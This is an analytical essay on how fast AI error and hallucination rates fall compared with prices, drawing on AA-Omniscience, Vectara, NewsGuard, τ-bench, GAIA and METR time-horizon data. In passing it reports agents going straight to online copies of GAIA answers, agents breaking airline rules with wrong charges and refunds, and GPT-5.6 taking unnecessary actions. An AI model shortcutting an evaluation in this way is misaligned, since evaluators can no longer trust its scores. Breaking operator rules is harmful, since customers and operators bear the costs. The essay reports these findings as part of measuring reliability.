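Abstaining on questions a model would get wrong is still an improvement. Gemini 3 Pro answered nearly every question on the original AA-Omniscience test and got 56% right. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55% right, but scores from Artificial Analysis imply that wrong answers fell from 40% of questions to 22%. It lost one right answer for every 18 wrong ones it avoided, whereas skipping questions at random would have removed more right answers than wrong ones. Argon reduced wrong answers further, but lost about one right answer for every three wrong ones it avoided.

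This kind of progress has a limit, though. The lowest hallucination rate on the original test, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that is unlikely to have known most of the answers. Once a model declines every question it is unsure about, it can become more useful only by learning more or by judging its own knowledge better. It would therefore be a mistake to expect Google's sevenfold yearly fall to continue.

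A single release can also reverse a fitted trend in the hallucination rate. The rate for OpenAI's models rose from 81% for GPT-5 to 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the share of questions answered wrongly fell from 49% to 38%. A trend fitted to those two rates would have predicted a further rise, but adding GPT-6 Astra's 51% turns the trend downwards.

One way around this is to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, then add up the harm. The table below shows the total harm for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon, with an abstention or a partly correct answer counted as one unit.

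| Harm from a wrong answer | Gemini 3 Pro, per 100 questions | Gemini 4 Argon, per 100 questions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 50 | 14% more |
| 2 | 84 | 57.5 | 1.5 times less |
| 10 | 404 | 117.5 | 3.4 times less |

The change from one model to the other is therefore a small step back or a large improvement, depending on how much harm a wrong answer would do. The first row may be about right for a trivia quiz, but the last row is closer for a lawyer who might file an invented citation in court.

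### Summaries of a supplied text

Models make far fewer false statements when they are given the relevant facts. Vectara, which builds AI search tools, has run a leaderboard that tests models under this condition since late 2023. Each model summarises a set of articles, and an automated classifier checks the summaries against the originals. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that contain at least one unsupported claim.

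By October 2025, the best models had little room left to improve their hallucination rates on article summaries. The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate* reports rates of 0.6% and 0.7% for the top two. The set has about 1,000 articles, so each model produced only six or seven flawed summaries, and a few mistakes by the classifier could change the ranking.

Plushcap's *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard* describes Vectara's move to a harder set of more than 7,700 articles, some of them longer and more complex. The lowest hallucination rate on the day of release in November was 3.3%, according to AI CERTs. The lowest published rate therefore rose about fivefold in a month purely because the articles were different, so the two figures can't be used in the same trend.

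The choice of judge also matters. FaithJudge, also linked to Vectara, uses a language model that is shown examples of hallucinations marked by people. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates on its tasks from 6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 21% for Qwen2.5-72B. The November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had a rate of 15.9%, and GPT-4.1, released the following April, had a rate of 11.9%. The rate fell by a quarter in five months and would roughly halve each year if that pace continued. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the pace is similar to the one for recall.

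### Answers with web search

Web search should help most with rare facts, since the model can look them up instead of relying on its training. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 suggests that search can help a lot. With web search on and prompts typical of ChatGPT use, the share of claims containing an error was 65% lower (a 2.9-fold fall) for GPT-5's reasoning version than for o3, released four months earlier. The share of responses with at least one major error was 78% lower (a 4.5-fold fall). If OpenAI had kept up that pace for a year, errors would have fallen faster than prices. But this is one comparison of two models by their own developer, and some of the gain may have come from a single change in training.

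Audits of answers about the news are less encouraging. Voronoi cites tests by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, in which AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of cases. An earlier BBC study, from February 2025, found significant problems in 51% of answers. The BBC used its own journalism, while the EBU's study covered many broadcasters and languages, so the six-point difference is weak evidence that the assistants had improved. Both studies also counted problems other than false statements, such as poor sourcing and missing context.

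NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has repeated the same procedure over a longer period. Its auditors choose false claims circulating in the news, ask ten leading chatbots about each claim, and record whether each chatbot repeats the claim, debunks it or declines to answer.

| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
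| Debunked it | 51% | 65% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |

Repeated falsehoods almost doubled, but this exaggerates the decline in quality because much of the change came from chatbots no longer declining to answer. Among the responses that gave an answer, the share repeating the false claim rose from 26% to 35%. NewsGuard linked the increase to web search, which let chatbots answer questions about recent events but also exposed them to unreliable sites. The false claims were different each time, and some may have been harder to spot than others, so we can't reliably estimate a yearly rate of change from these figures either.

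NewsGuard's results don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's. OpenAI used ordinary prompts, whereas NewsGuard deliberately chose subjects on which false information was easy to find. A chatbot could become more accurate on most questions and still do worse on those subjects.

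## Are models failing less often on tasks they can already do?

Models are failing less often on tasks they can already do, but this improvement looks slower than the fall in prices. In a test of airline customer service, a small model from March 2024 failed 44% of the time when it repeated a task it had already done successfully. A leading model from April 2026 failed 8% of the time, a 2.2-fold fall each year. The study that reported these results still found only small gains in reliability, partly because one of its measures gives a perfect score to an agent that fails every time.

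### Easy questions with clean answer keys

Developers tend to stop using a benchmark once models score 90 to 95% on it, and they often blame the remaining errors on faulty questions. Vendrow et al. (2025) tested this explanation in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They gave several models questions from 15 older benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, logic and reading. They inspected every question that any model got wrong, corrected mistakes in the answer key, and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. A perfect model should score 100% on the remaining questions.

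None of the 24 models tested answered every question correctly. OpenAI's o1, at its high reasoning setting, came closest, with an average error rate of 0.75% on the text benchmarks. It made no mistakes on ten of the 15 question sets but got 2 of 274 grade-school word problems wrong. The weakest model, Mistral Small, had an average error rate of 11%.

Some of the failures followed a pattern. When asked which of two events happened second, three of the models named the first one more than 85% of the time. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up when a division had come out exactly, answering 738 when a school trip needed 737 buses. On similar problems, it made this mistake 20% of the time when the right answer was a prime number. Users could in theory avoid such a predictable failure, but few would think to check whether the answer was prime.

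The results include a few pairs of successive models, which give a rough idea of how quickly errors on easy questions were falling in 2024.

| Models | Time between them | Average error rate | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June to October | 4 months | 1.83% to 1.08% | 1.7-fold |
| GPT-4o, August to November | 3 months | 2.40% to 2.48% | None |
| o1-preview to o1 (high) | 3 months | 2.49% to 0.75% | 3.3-fold |

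Part of o1's gain came from its high reasoning setting, since its error rate at the medium setting was 1.27%. The three results differ too much and cover periods too short to give a yearly rate.

These tests are also too small to measure very low error rates. A model that makes no mistakes on 274 questions could still have a true error rate of about 1.1%, at 95% confidence. Demonstrating 99.9% reliability would take about 3,000 questions without a failure.

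Newer models still get some very simple problems wrong. Sato (2026) found in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* that GPT-5.2 could not tell whether the string 11000 contains an odd or even number of ones, or whether a short string of brackets was balanced. Sato proposes measuring a model's zero-error horizon, the largest problem size up to which it makes no mistakes. A single failure on a small problem limits the horizon, so it can stay short even if the error rate falls a long way.

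### How faulty questions hide progress

Faulty questions put a floor under the measured error rate. Let f be the share of questions that are faulty, m the chance that the marking scheme rejects a model's answer to one of them, and e the model's error rate on the sound questions. Then

measured error rate = (1 − f)·e + f·m

The floor is f·m. The table gives estimates of it for GSM8K and SVAMP, two sets of school mathematics problems, and for the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

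| Benchmark | Faulty questions | Measured errors, original | Measured errors, cleaned | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (sample) | 27 of 300 | 3.4% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| SVAMP | 30 of 300 | 6.3% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| τ-bench, airline | 24 of 50 | 48% | 32% | 32% |

The mathematics figures are averages across the models Vendrow and colleagues tested. The τ-bench figures come from Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* pages, which give one model's results on both versions of the test. GSM8K has nearly as many faulty questions as SVAMP but a much lower floor, because models usually gave the answer in the key even when the question was faulty.

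If a model halved its real errors on SVAMP, its measured error rate would only drop from 6.3% to about 5.5%. The problem is worse on τ-bench. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the cleaned version, some answer keys had the wrong passenger details, and others required the agent to cancel flights against the airline's policy. An agent that completed every sound task but did no better than GPT-5.2 on the faulty ones would still appear to fail about a third of the time.

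Price series largely avoid this problem because they track the price of reaching a fixed score. Comparing them with error rates on an uncleaned benchmark therefore makes reliability seem to improve more slowly than it does. Cleaning can introduce a smaller bias in the other direction. Vendrow and colleagues inspected only questions that some model had got wrong, so whenever they mistook a fair question for an ambiguous one, they removed a real failure.

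### Running the same task several times

A single benchmark run can't show whether an agent would succeed again on the same task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested this with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over about two years up to May 2026. They used the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and passes only if it leaves the booking database in the right state. They also used 165 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning.

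Their protocol was to run each task five times under identical conditions. In further runs, they reworded the instructions, changed data formats or made tools fail a fifth of the time. After an agent finished a task, they also asked it how confident it was. From this data they calculated twelve metrics, grouped into consistency, predictability, robustness and safety.

Two simpler measures show why repeat runs matter. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds at least once in k runs, and pass^k is the share on which it succeeds every time. If each run independently has a 90% chance of success, then

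pass@5 = 1 − 0.1⁵ = 99.999%

pass^5 = 0.9⁵ = 59%

Pass^5 is the share of tasks an agent completes in all five runs. An agent that always fails on the same tenth of tasks and always succeeds on the rest would score 90% on both pass^1 and pass^5. If failures were instead independent and equally likely on every task, the agent would need a success rate of about 98% per run to score 90% on pass^5. Pass^k can also hide early progress. Under the same assumptions, cutting the error rate per run from 50% to 25% only reduces the share of tasks with at least one failure in five runs from 97% to 76%.

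Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency differently. They average (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. A task therefore scores 1 whether the agent always fails or always succeeds. If an agent went from always failing to succeeding in 60% of runs on every task, and then in 90%, its consistency would drop from 1 to 0.04 and then rise only to 0.64.

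Outcome consistency can therefore stay flat while errors fall a lot. The scores on Princeton University's pages for *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* show that this happened on the τ-bench tasks.

| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | March 2024 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
| Success rate | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
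| Tasks with mixed results | 7 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 5 of 26 |
| Failure rate when repeating a success | 44% | 13% | 8% |

The last two rows are calculated from the two above them, assuming three runs per task, because the published scores for these models fit three runs and not the five in the protocol. For each successful run, the bottom row measures how often the other runs of the same task failed, which is close to how often a model fails on a task it can already do.

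By that measure, failures fell about 2.2-fold a year between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, and the overall error rate fell about 1.9-fold a year. Prices fell much faster, by five- to tenfold a year. But Claude 3 Haiku was a small, cheap model and GPT-5.5 a leading one, so some of the improvement came from using a bigger model. With only 26 tasks, different results on a few of them would change these rates noticeably.

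GAIA has similar cases. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists two agents with the same outcome consistency, 0.84, but accuracies of 12.9% and 79.2%. When consistency is equal, an agent's chance of failing when it repeats a task it solved is inversely proportional to its accuracy, so that chance was about six times lower for the more accurate agent.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee consistent results. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists 62.8% accuracy on GAIA and an outcome consistency of 0.60, which means the model got at least 40% of the questions right on some runs and wrong on others. When it repeated a question it had answered correctly, it failed 20 to 24% of the time on GAIA, compared with 8% on τ-bench.

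The consistency scores in an earlier preprint of the study were too low. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the old formula overestimated the variation between runs, so any task with mixed results scored zero. Under the corrected formula, a task with four successes in five runs scores 0.36. The old scores still show the share of tasks on which every run had the same result. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting had an old score of 0.54 on τ-bench, so its runs all had the same result on 14 of the 26 tasks. The final version also added newer models, and reliability still improved much more slowly than accuracy.

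### What else improved

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that calibration and safety have improved noticeably, while consistency and discrimination have improved little. Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. A well-calibrated agent that is 80% confident on a group of tasks succeeds on about 80% of them. Discrimination is how well an agent gives higher confidence to the tasks it gets right than to the ones it gets wrong, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

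Part of the improvement in calibration on τ-bench may come from higher accuracy. Claude 3 Haiku's calibration score was 0.33 and GPT-5.5's was 0.89, where 1 means no gap between confidence and success. The study found that agents were badly overconfident on τ-bench. If they were overconfident at every confidence level, their average confidence was their success rate plus the calibration gap, or about 88% for Claude 3 Haiku, 88% for GPT-5.2 and 91% for GPT-5.5. On this estimate, the models' stated confidence hardly changed while their success rates rose towards it.

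The evidence from GAIA is stronger. One agent with 68.5% accuracy had a calibration score of 0.97, so its confidence must have been close to its success rate. If it had always claimed to be 90% sure, its score would have been below 0.8.

Discrimination matters more for deciding which results to check. Suppose an agent fails on 20 of 100 tasks and a person has time to check 30. If the agent's confidence carries no information, checking the 30 results with the lowest confidence will catch about six failures. With perfect discrimination, the same check would catch all 20. On τ-bench, discrimination rose from 0.41 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.72 for GPT-5.5. GAIA shows no such trend, as two of the least accurate agents scored 0.73 and 0.76, while the most accurate scored 0.57.

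Robustness had little room to improve in some areas because most agents already handled failing tools and altered data formats well, at least for the limited set of changes tested. Reworded instructions caused more trouble, especially on GAIA. The agent with 79.2% accuracy there kept 88% of its successes after rewording, so its error rate rose from about 21% to 30%.

The study defines safety as following the airline's rules and limiting the harm from mistakes. A language model judged the transcripts. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule on 64% of the τ-bench tasks and GPT-5.5 on 6%, a tenfold fall in about two years, or threefold a year. That is the fastest improvement among these measures, but GPT-5.5 did no better than GPT-5.2, which broke a rule on 5%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

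The way the overall reliability score combines these results makes progress look small. The score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and leaves out safety. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku already scored 0.98 for robustness, and much of its 0.74 for consistency came from failing the same tasks every time. Its overall score was 0.70, compared with 0.89 for GPT-5.5, and more than four fifths of the difference came from predictability.

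Progress was slower still on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable overall than their predecessors. The authors suggest that open-ended web research offers more ways to fail than a customer-service system with a fixed set of tools. Faulty questions may also contribute, since they cleaned τ-bench but not GAIA. *H2O.ai Tops the General AI Assistant Test*, a post by an AI company, estimates that about 5% of GAIA's answers are wrong or ambiguous.

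Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of tackling a task, which makes their results vary more. Their formula could also explain the finding, because a small model that fails a task every time scores as perfectly consistent. Agents of all sizes tended to use the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, which would make their work harder to audit even when the result was right.

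### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

Measuring reliability separately from accuracy is useful because two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can differ in how predictable their failures are. One objection is that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model, which would always be right, and therefore consistent, and could truthfully claim to be certain every time. But they point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

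The objection applies more strongly to consistency as accuracy rises. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time overall could have an outcome consistency as low as 0.36, depending on how its failures are spread. At 99% accuracy, the lowest possible score is 0.96. But high accuracy on a benchmark doesn't ensure that an agent can handle reworded instructions, or that its rare mistakes will be harmless.

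In *New Paper*, an essay about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider whether people might tolerate unpredictable failures if they were rare enough. They think unsupervised agents in high-stakes work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for that, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to get there. If errors kept halving roughly every year, as they have on τ-bench, cutting GPT-5.5's error rate from 20% to 0.1% would take nearly eight years.

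They also acknowledge that reliability could improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly. If their reliability score kept rising at the same rate, it would reach 100% in about three years. They don't expect that, because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be about as hard as the last. If each cut also took as long as the last, unreliability would fall by a constant factor every year, as prices roughly do, and the only disagreement would be over how large that factor is.

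### Two benchmarks with one scaffold each

The Princeton results may reflect the software around the models as much as the models themselves. An agent's scaffold is the program that gives a model its tools and manages the steps of a task. The study used one scaffold for each benchmark, and a different one could have given very different error rates.

The same research group found that changing the scaffold can greatly affect results on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* page lists the model's score on the hard version as 33% with the general-purpose scaffold that the reliability study used for GAIA, and 78% with Anthropic's Claude Code. The failure rate therefore fell from 67% to 22% without any change to the model, and the cost of the test fell from $127 to $87. Some of the difference may come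 from marking, because Princeton University's *HAL* page says the group also fixed a few grading errors.

GAIA scores vary with the scaffold too. Steel.dev, which compiles agent leaderboards, lists systems that score 92% by combining several models, while the best agent in the reliability study reached 79%. The two figures may not cover the same questions, and answers to some GAIA questions are online. Rabanser and colleagues found that their agents sometimes went directly to a copy of the answers, so they blocked the sites they knew about for the final version.

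A company that upgrades to a model with better average scores can still see new failures on tasks the old model did reliably. In July 2026, Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* compared GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5 on 711 private business workflows. Toloka, which sells AI evaluation services, found that the newer models scored 3.7 to 8.7 percentage points lower at matched effort settings, even though they did better on most public tests of agents. They often found the right information but then took unnecessary actions, such as creating duplicate records. On workflows where GPT-5.5 reliably succeeded and GPT-5.6 reliably failed, two thirds of the failures came from unnecessary actions or from writing a wrong value.

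## How fast do failures on tasks of a fixed length decline?

The odds that a leading agent fails a software task of a given length have fallen roughly three- to fivefold a year since 2023, while prices have fallen five- to tenfold a year. Among models released since 2024, the odds have fallen about as fast as prices, but the best models also became more expensive to run. These failure rates of decline are inferred from how fast the length of task that agents can complete has grown, and nobody has measured them directly. The conversion depends heavily on how quickly success drops off as tasks get longer.

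### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a research non-profit, measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. Agents are typically several times faster than human experts on the tasks they complete.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. METR has since expanded the set to 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person anywhere from about a second to 30 hours. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to try them and averages the times of those who succeed. It uses expert estimates for the other tasks. Each AI agent attempts every task several times, and each attempt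 either passes or fails.

METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success on a task of length t, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and the slope β sets how sharply success drops as tasks get longer. The odds of failing, (1 − p)/p, are then simply

(t/h)^β

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of just under 12 hours (719 minutes) and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. At an 80% chance of success, the odds of failing are one to four, so (70/719)^β = 1/4 and β is about 0.6. On the same curve, Opus 4.6 has an 18% chance of failing a one-hour task.

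### From longer horizons to fewer failures

If an agent's horizon doubles while the task stays the same length, the odds of failure fall by a factor of 2^β. With β at 0.6, that factor is 1.5, so each doubling cuts the odds by only about a third. METR found that the horizons of leading models had doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. That is 2.8 doublings a year, so the odds of failure would fall by a factor of 2^(0.6 × 2.8), or about 3.2, each year. At that pace, the failure rate on a one-hour task would take 2.7 years to drop from 18% to 1%. If prices fell five- to tenfold a year over the same period, the work would become 75 to 480 times cheaper.

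But the slope of 0.6 comes from one model and may be too low. When METR made all agents share a single slope, the curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than curves with separate slopes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) got the same result in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. With a shared slope, METR estimates Opus 4.6's time horizon at roughly 8 hours 20 minutes for 50% success and 1 hour 35 minutes for 80%, which implies a slope of about 0.84.

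The doubling time also depends on the period measured. METR's figure for the time since 2024 is 89 days. The table shows how much the odds of failure fall each year under each combination.

| Slope | Doubling every 131 days (since 2023) | Doubling every 89 days (since 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3.2-fold | 5.5-fold |
| 0.84 | 5.1-fold | 11-fold |

The decline in the last column is as fast as the fall in prices, and it covers roughly the same period as the best price estimates, which come from 2024 and 2025. This is some of the strongest evidence against the hypothesis that reliability improves more slowly than cost. But METR's trend tracks the strongest agents regardless of cost, and those agents have become more expensive to run. If agents' tasks follow the same pattern as the science questions in Gundlach and colleagues' study, failures at a fixed price have fallen more slowly than prices.

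The odds of failure also fall faster than the failure rate when failures are common. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a year before Opus 4.6, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Between the two models, the failure rate fell from 20% to about 9% on 15-minute tasks (2.2-fold) and from about 50% to 18% on one-hour tasks (2.7-fold). The comparison is rough because the estimates come from different versions of METR's task set, but both falls are much smaller than the fall in prices.

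### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

The conversion assumes that a task's difficulty for an agent rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's results for 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty based on which models could do it, then compared that with the time a person needs. Difficulty rose fairly steadily overall but hardly changed among tasks that take a person 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

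In Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, an agent's ability determines its odds of failing a given task, and their estimates of ability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of METR's published horizons. Each doubling of a published horizon therefore came with a roughly constant proportional cut in the odds of failure, even where the published figure was a poor estimate of the true horizon.

The doubling time seems fairly solid too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the yearly fall in failures. The true doubling time could be different if METR gave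 its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because they are self-contained and a program can mark the results. *Research acceleration* (2026) is OpenAI's study of its own researchers' use of agents. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, and agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference. METR's curve for Opus 4.6, an older model, implies about a 70% chance of success on a three-hour task. Failure rates on METR's tasks are therefore a poor guide to how often an agent will fail at a particular job, even if the trend is similar.

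### Do higher-reliability horizons grow at the same rate?

Most users need an agent to succeed far more than half the time. METR expects horizons at higher reliability levels to grow at about the same rate as the 50% horizon, because the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar. In the original study, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a comparable rate for cybersecurity tasks, with the 80% horizon doubling every 4.7 months, or about 143 days. If the slopes were like those of METR's agents, the odds of failing a cybersecurity task of a given length would fall roughly three- to fourfold a year.

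METR's expectation follows from its curve if the slope stays the same. The horizon for any success rate p is

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

so with a fixed β, every horizon is a fixed fraction of h and they all double together. But METR calculates the 50% and 80% horizons from the same curve, so their agreement mainly shows that slopes haven't drifted much. It can't rule out a different trend at 99%, where METR has too little data. Individual models also depart from the pattern. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about twelvefold and the 80% horizon less than fivefold.

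Even if all the horizons grow together, failure rates need not fall at the same pace. A horizon that doubles every 131 days grows 6.9-fold a year, similar to the trend in prices. But that growth is in the length of tasks agents can do at the same failure rate. To go from 50% to 99% success on tasks of a fixed length, an agent's horizon has to grow about 2,100-fold if the slope is 0.6, or 240-fold if it is 0.84. At METR's 131-day doubling time, that would take about four years with the first slope and just under three with the second.

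### Why longer tasks fail more often

A simple explanation is that small errors compound. If a task has n steps, each with an independent probability p of success, and any failed step ruins the result, the whole task succeeds with probability p^n. An agent that gets 99% of steps right will complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time, while one that gets 99.9% right will complete it about 90% of the time.

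The philosopher Toby Ord turned this into a model of METR's data in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time that a task requires. The probability of success is then

p = 2^(−t/h)

and the 50% horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive material. Doubling a task's length squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Ord's model puts the 80% horizon at 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, which he considered within the margin of error.

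If Ord's model were right, failure rates would fall about as fast as prices. With a constant hazard rate, and when failures are rare, the failure rate is proportional to task length divided by the horizon (t/h), so each doubling of the horizon halves it. A horizon that doubles every 131 days would therefore cut failures on short tasks 6.9-fold a year, which is in the middle of the range for price declines.

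Gus Hamilton tested the model by fitting a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the hazard rate can rise or fall as tasks get longer:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

A shape parameter k of 1 gives Ord's constant hazard rate, and a value below 1 means the hazard rate declines as a task goes on. Hamilton found that k was significantly below 1 for every model, clustering around 0.6, and that it changed little as models improved. With k at 0.6, each doubling of the horizon divides failures on short tasks by 2^0.6, or about 1.5, instead of by 2. Failures then fall 3.2-fold a year instead of 6.9-fold.

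Ord accepted the correction in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because k was below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have been enough, since adding a parameter to a curve never makes its fit worse.

The hazard rate may decline because some tasks suit an agent and others don't, rather than because agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. METR's data show whether an attempt passed, not when it went wrong, and a mixture of tasks could produce the same curve because the agent would fail some short tasks and still succeed on some very long ones. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts in METR's data had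 the same result every time, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent. Much of the failure rate at a given length therefore comes from tasks an agent can't do at all, not just from random slips at each step.

### What a 12-hour horizon implies at 99%

The curves are reasonably close near the 50% mark but differ greatly at high success rates. The table compares them for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. All the 99% horizons are extrapolations, and the last column assumes the 50% horizon doubles every 131 days.

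| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Yearly fall in failures on short tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 3 h 50 min | 10 minutes | 6.9-fold |
| Logistic, slope 0.84 | 2 h 20 min | 3 minutes | 5.1-fold |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 1 h 50 min | 40 seconds | 3.2-fold |
| Logistic, slope 0.6 | 1 h 10 min | 20 seconds | 3.2-fold |

The longest 99% horizon is about 30 times the shortest. Even the longest is only a small fraction of the same agent's 50% horizon.

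Hamilton found that the logistic curve fitted METR's data slightly better than the Weibull. Ord slightly favours the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, and he reports that its 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve's. In the table, the Weibull gives a longer horizon than the logistic curve with a slope of 0.6. It gives a shorter one when both curves are fitted to the same results, because a Weibull with shape 0.6 is about as steep around the 50% mark as a logistic curve with a slope of 0.83. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

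### Why nobody has measured the 99% horizon

METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks. An agent would have to pass about 300 tasks of similar length without a failure to demonstrate 99% reliability at 95% confidence, and METR has 228 tasks covering all lengths. Most of the added tasks would have to be very short, and short tasks are harder to design and make it harder to measure reliably how long humans take. 99% horizons would also be much more sensitive to faulty tasks.

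Even the 80% horizon depends on the choice of curve. When METR fitted the results for Opus 4.6 in about a dozen ways, the model's 80% horizon varied about twofold and its 50% horizon 1.5-fold. For recent models, reasonable alternatives to METR's standard curve lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

Much of this sensitivity comes from mistakes on very easy tasks. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on tasks that take a person a few seconds, but agents sometimes fail them, and fitting those failures flattens the whole curve. METR showed the effect by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. The new horizons imply a slope above 0.9 instead of 0.6, so a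 small number of failures on easy tasks had greatly lowered the estimate.

Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. METR estimates that 80% of its expert guesses are within a factor of four of a task's true length. A rough correction for this noise changed Opus 4.6's horizons to 7 hours 38 minutes at 50% success and 1 hour 16 minutes at 80%. These horizons imply a slope of 0.77 and a 4.4-fold yearly fall in the odds of failure, though METR warns that the correction is very uncertain.

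These adjustments suggest that failures on tasks of about an hour are falling faster than a slope of 0.6 implies. Mistakes on very easy tasks may follow a different trend. One of METR's alternative curves caps every agent's success rate at 99.5%, a figure loosely inspired by research in which people failed trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time. Under that curve, a longer horizon cannot bring the failure rate below 0.5%. METR assumed this cap rather than measuring it, but if agents have such a limit, their reliability on short tasks will level off while prices keep falling.

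Recent progress is also hard to measure on long tasks. Only 31 of METR's tasks take eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of those. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. A November update from METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

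### Comparing agents with people

People also fall short of 99% success on these tasks. According to Ord's 2025 essay, the people METR hired completed about 50% of tasks that were an hour and a half long and more than 20% of 12-hour tasks. With a constant hazard rate, they would have completed only about 6% of the 12-hour tasks. Hamilton estimated k at 0.37 for people, so a person would do better than an agent with the same 50% horizon on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. Ord cautions that the human figures combine people of different abilities, which could by itself flatten the curve.

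One proposal is to measure the longest task on which an agent is more reliable than a person, rather than the longest it can complete at a fixed success rate. On METR's original estimates, GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2.3 hours, but it was more reliable than the human testers on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours. This comparison may be more useful to an employer deciding whether to give a job to an agent, because an employee might also fail.

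But the result is extremely sensitive to the human data. Claude Opus 4.5's curve had almost the same slope as the human one, so the two crossed only at a task length of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The human testers may have had weak incentives to finish the hardest tasks. If people could complete half of all 16-hour tasks, instead of the 22% that METR's curve implies, Opus 4.5 would be more reliable than people only on tasks shorter than 36 minutes.

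## Do failure rates in industry follow experience curves?

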